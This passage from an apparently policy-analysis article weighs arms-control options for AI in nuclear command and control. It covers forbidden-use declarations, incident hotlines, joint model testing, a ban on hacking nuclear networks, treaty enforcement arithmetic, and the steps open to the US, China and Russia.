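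A declaration of forbidden uses would be more useful if it named specific tasks. For instance, a government could declare that no AI will authenticate a launch order, and that no AI assessment will reach the leader until an officer has compared it with the raw sensor data. Rivals could not directly verify compliance, but officers could cite the declaration when refusing an improper request, and a violation would cause a scandal if it leaked.

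Su and colleagues propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, modelled on the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a 2013 American–Russian link for cyber incidents. A message sent over such a hotline is most convincing when it predicts something the other side can see. Suppose faulty software raises an alarm and American bombers take off. An American officer calls Moscow to say that the alarm was false and that the bombers will turn back within ten minutes. The Russians have no reason to trust the call, since an attacker might say the same thing, but their radars can show whether the bombers turn back.

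A hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The new channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way, so the two countries should test it regularly and agree in advance which incidents require a call.

Some crises also move too fast for a call. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said Pakistan had only 30–45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. For such close neighbours, a promise not to fire missiles near each other's command centres would help more than a promise to explain such launches.

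Rivals could also study how AI fails. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. A government would not want to describe faults in its own warning system, but American, Chinese and Russian researchers could test the same publicly available model in invented crises and compare how often it fabricates evidence or mistakes a precaution for an attack. Technical specialists told Wehsener and colleagues that countries could share testing standards without revealing secret methods. The test results could give officials on each side the same reasons for caution, though they would not show how any country's secret system behaves.

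Undersea drones are harder to regulate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea, and captains could see whether the other side's ships complied. Su and colleagues suggest similar rules for activities that involve AI, and also suggest minimising encounters with missile submarines. But a country cannot tell its rival to keep drones away from a submarine without revealing where the submarine is. The two countries could still agree on what a drone must do after an accidental encounter.

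### A ban on hacking nuclear command

AI gives governments another reason to keep hackers out of each other's command systems. An intruder could corrupt the data an AI uses and cause a false warning that might look like an ordinary fault. Experts in a Chinese–American dialogue cited by Su and colleagues warned that spying on nuclear networks, or attacking networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, could undermine stability. They also warned that a third party might hack a nuclear system to provoke a war.

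An agreement not to hack nuclear command has a big advantage over a limit on AI because each country can look for violations on its own networks, without letting foreign inspectors into its command centres. But defenders may miss an intruder or blame the wrong country. They also cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, because the same access can serve both purposes. A ban that allowed spying would therefore be very hard to enforce.

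Deciding which systems to protect would also be hard. Nuclear and conventional forces share many links, so a broad ban would put large parts of an enemy's conventional network off limits in wartime. Under a narrow ban, an attack on a conventional network might still blind the nuclear forces. The United States would have to give up some "left of launch" cyberattacks, which aim to disable missiles before they are fired, and Russia and China would have to give up similar options against American forces.

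### A binding treaty or smaller steps

The best argument for a treaty is that informal promises are easy to abandon. President Trump rescinded Biden's rules on AI in nuclear decisions, and his understanding with Xi has no public text. Treaty negotiators would have to define terms such as "human control". A treaty can also require countries to give notice before leaving. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required six months' notice, which gave other governments time to respond when the United States withdrew in 2019.

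But a treaty works only if the parties are willing to keep it. The 1972 convention against biological weapons is binding but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after joining. A country could secretly break a ban on AI in warning analysis in the same way, leaving a rival that obeyed it worse off.

A calculation shows which bans might hold. Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating, *d* the chance that others catch it and *P* the penalty if they do. A government that weighs only these factors will comply if *dP* is greater than *G*. If inspectors have an 85% chance of catching it, the penalty must be more than about 1.2 times the gain. If the chance is 14%, as with software that runs only in a crisis, the penalty must be more than seven times the gain.

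If inspectors are unlikely to catch cheating, a ban holds best where countries have little to gain by cheating. Most leaders do not want AI to launch nuclear weapons, so a treaty against that might survive with weak verification. They are much more interested in AI that interprets warnings or suggests options, and violations of a ban on those uses would be just as hard to detect. The easiest treaty to keep would therefore leave out the uses that worry many specialists most. It could still restrain a less cautious future leader, although a government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack would have more to gain from breaking it.

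Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an early goal, and think none is in operation yet. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing, would be one example. Intelligence agencies are more likely to spot tests of such a large object than a change in software. But a government could claim its drones carry only conventional weapons, so the ban might have to cover every uncrewed craft able to carry a nuclear weapon. Militaries would find such a broad ban much harder to accept.

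The wording of a launch ban would also affect which systems it covers. A treaty against launches by "AI" might not affect Russia's Perimeter system, which is rule-based. Requiring a human decision before every launch would cover Perimeter, but Russia would then have to explain what the people in its reserve command post do.

Smaller steps, such as a hotline or a joint study, are more realistic for now. They can start within months and require little trust between rivals. Wehsener and colleagues see considerable obstacles to full arms control for AI, partly because governments are still unsure what they would gain or lose from the technology. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) finds that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the UN resolution can achieve.

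Governments might also use such steps to avoid harder ones. After the Shenzhen summit, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the leaders' words on nuclear war but told reporters, "We need much more than rhetoric." An untested channel may be worse than none if leaders take more risks because they expect it to work.

### What each capital would have to do

Washington could start by publishing what Trump and Xi agreed and saying whether it applies to the analysis of nuclear warnings. It could also name the office that will answer the AI incident channel at any hour. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting and a president willing to accept international limits. In September Trump said the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up", which makes inspections of American systems very unlikely while he is president.

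China would have to keep talking when relations are bad. It could also publish a list of forbidden uses of AI that goes beyond the decision to launch nuclear weapons. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A treaty on how countries use AI would not require China to reveal how many warheads it has, so China might find it more acceptable. But inspections would still worry China, which relies partly on secrecy to protect its small nuclear force.

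Russia could start by publicly pledging human control, as the other recognised nuclear powers have. A binding treaty would require it to explain Perimeter and probably to accept inspectors again. Russia opposed the UN resolution, arguing that the nuclear powers should talk first, and the dialogue promised in Shenzhen would let three of them do so. The three leaders have not said when the dialogue will begin or whether it will cover AI.
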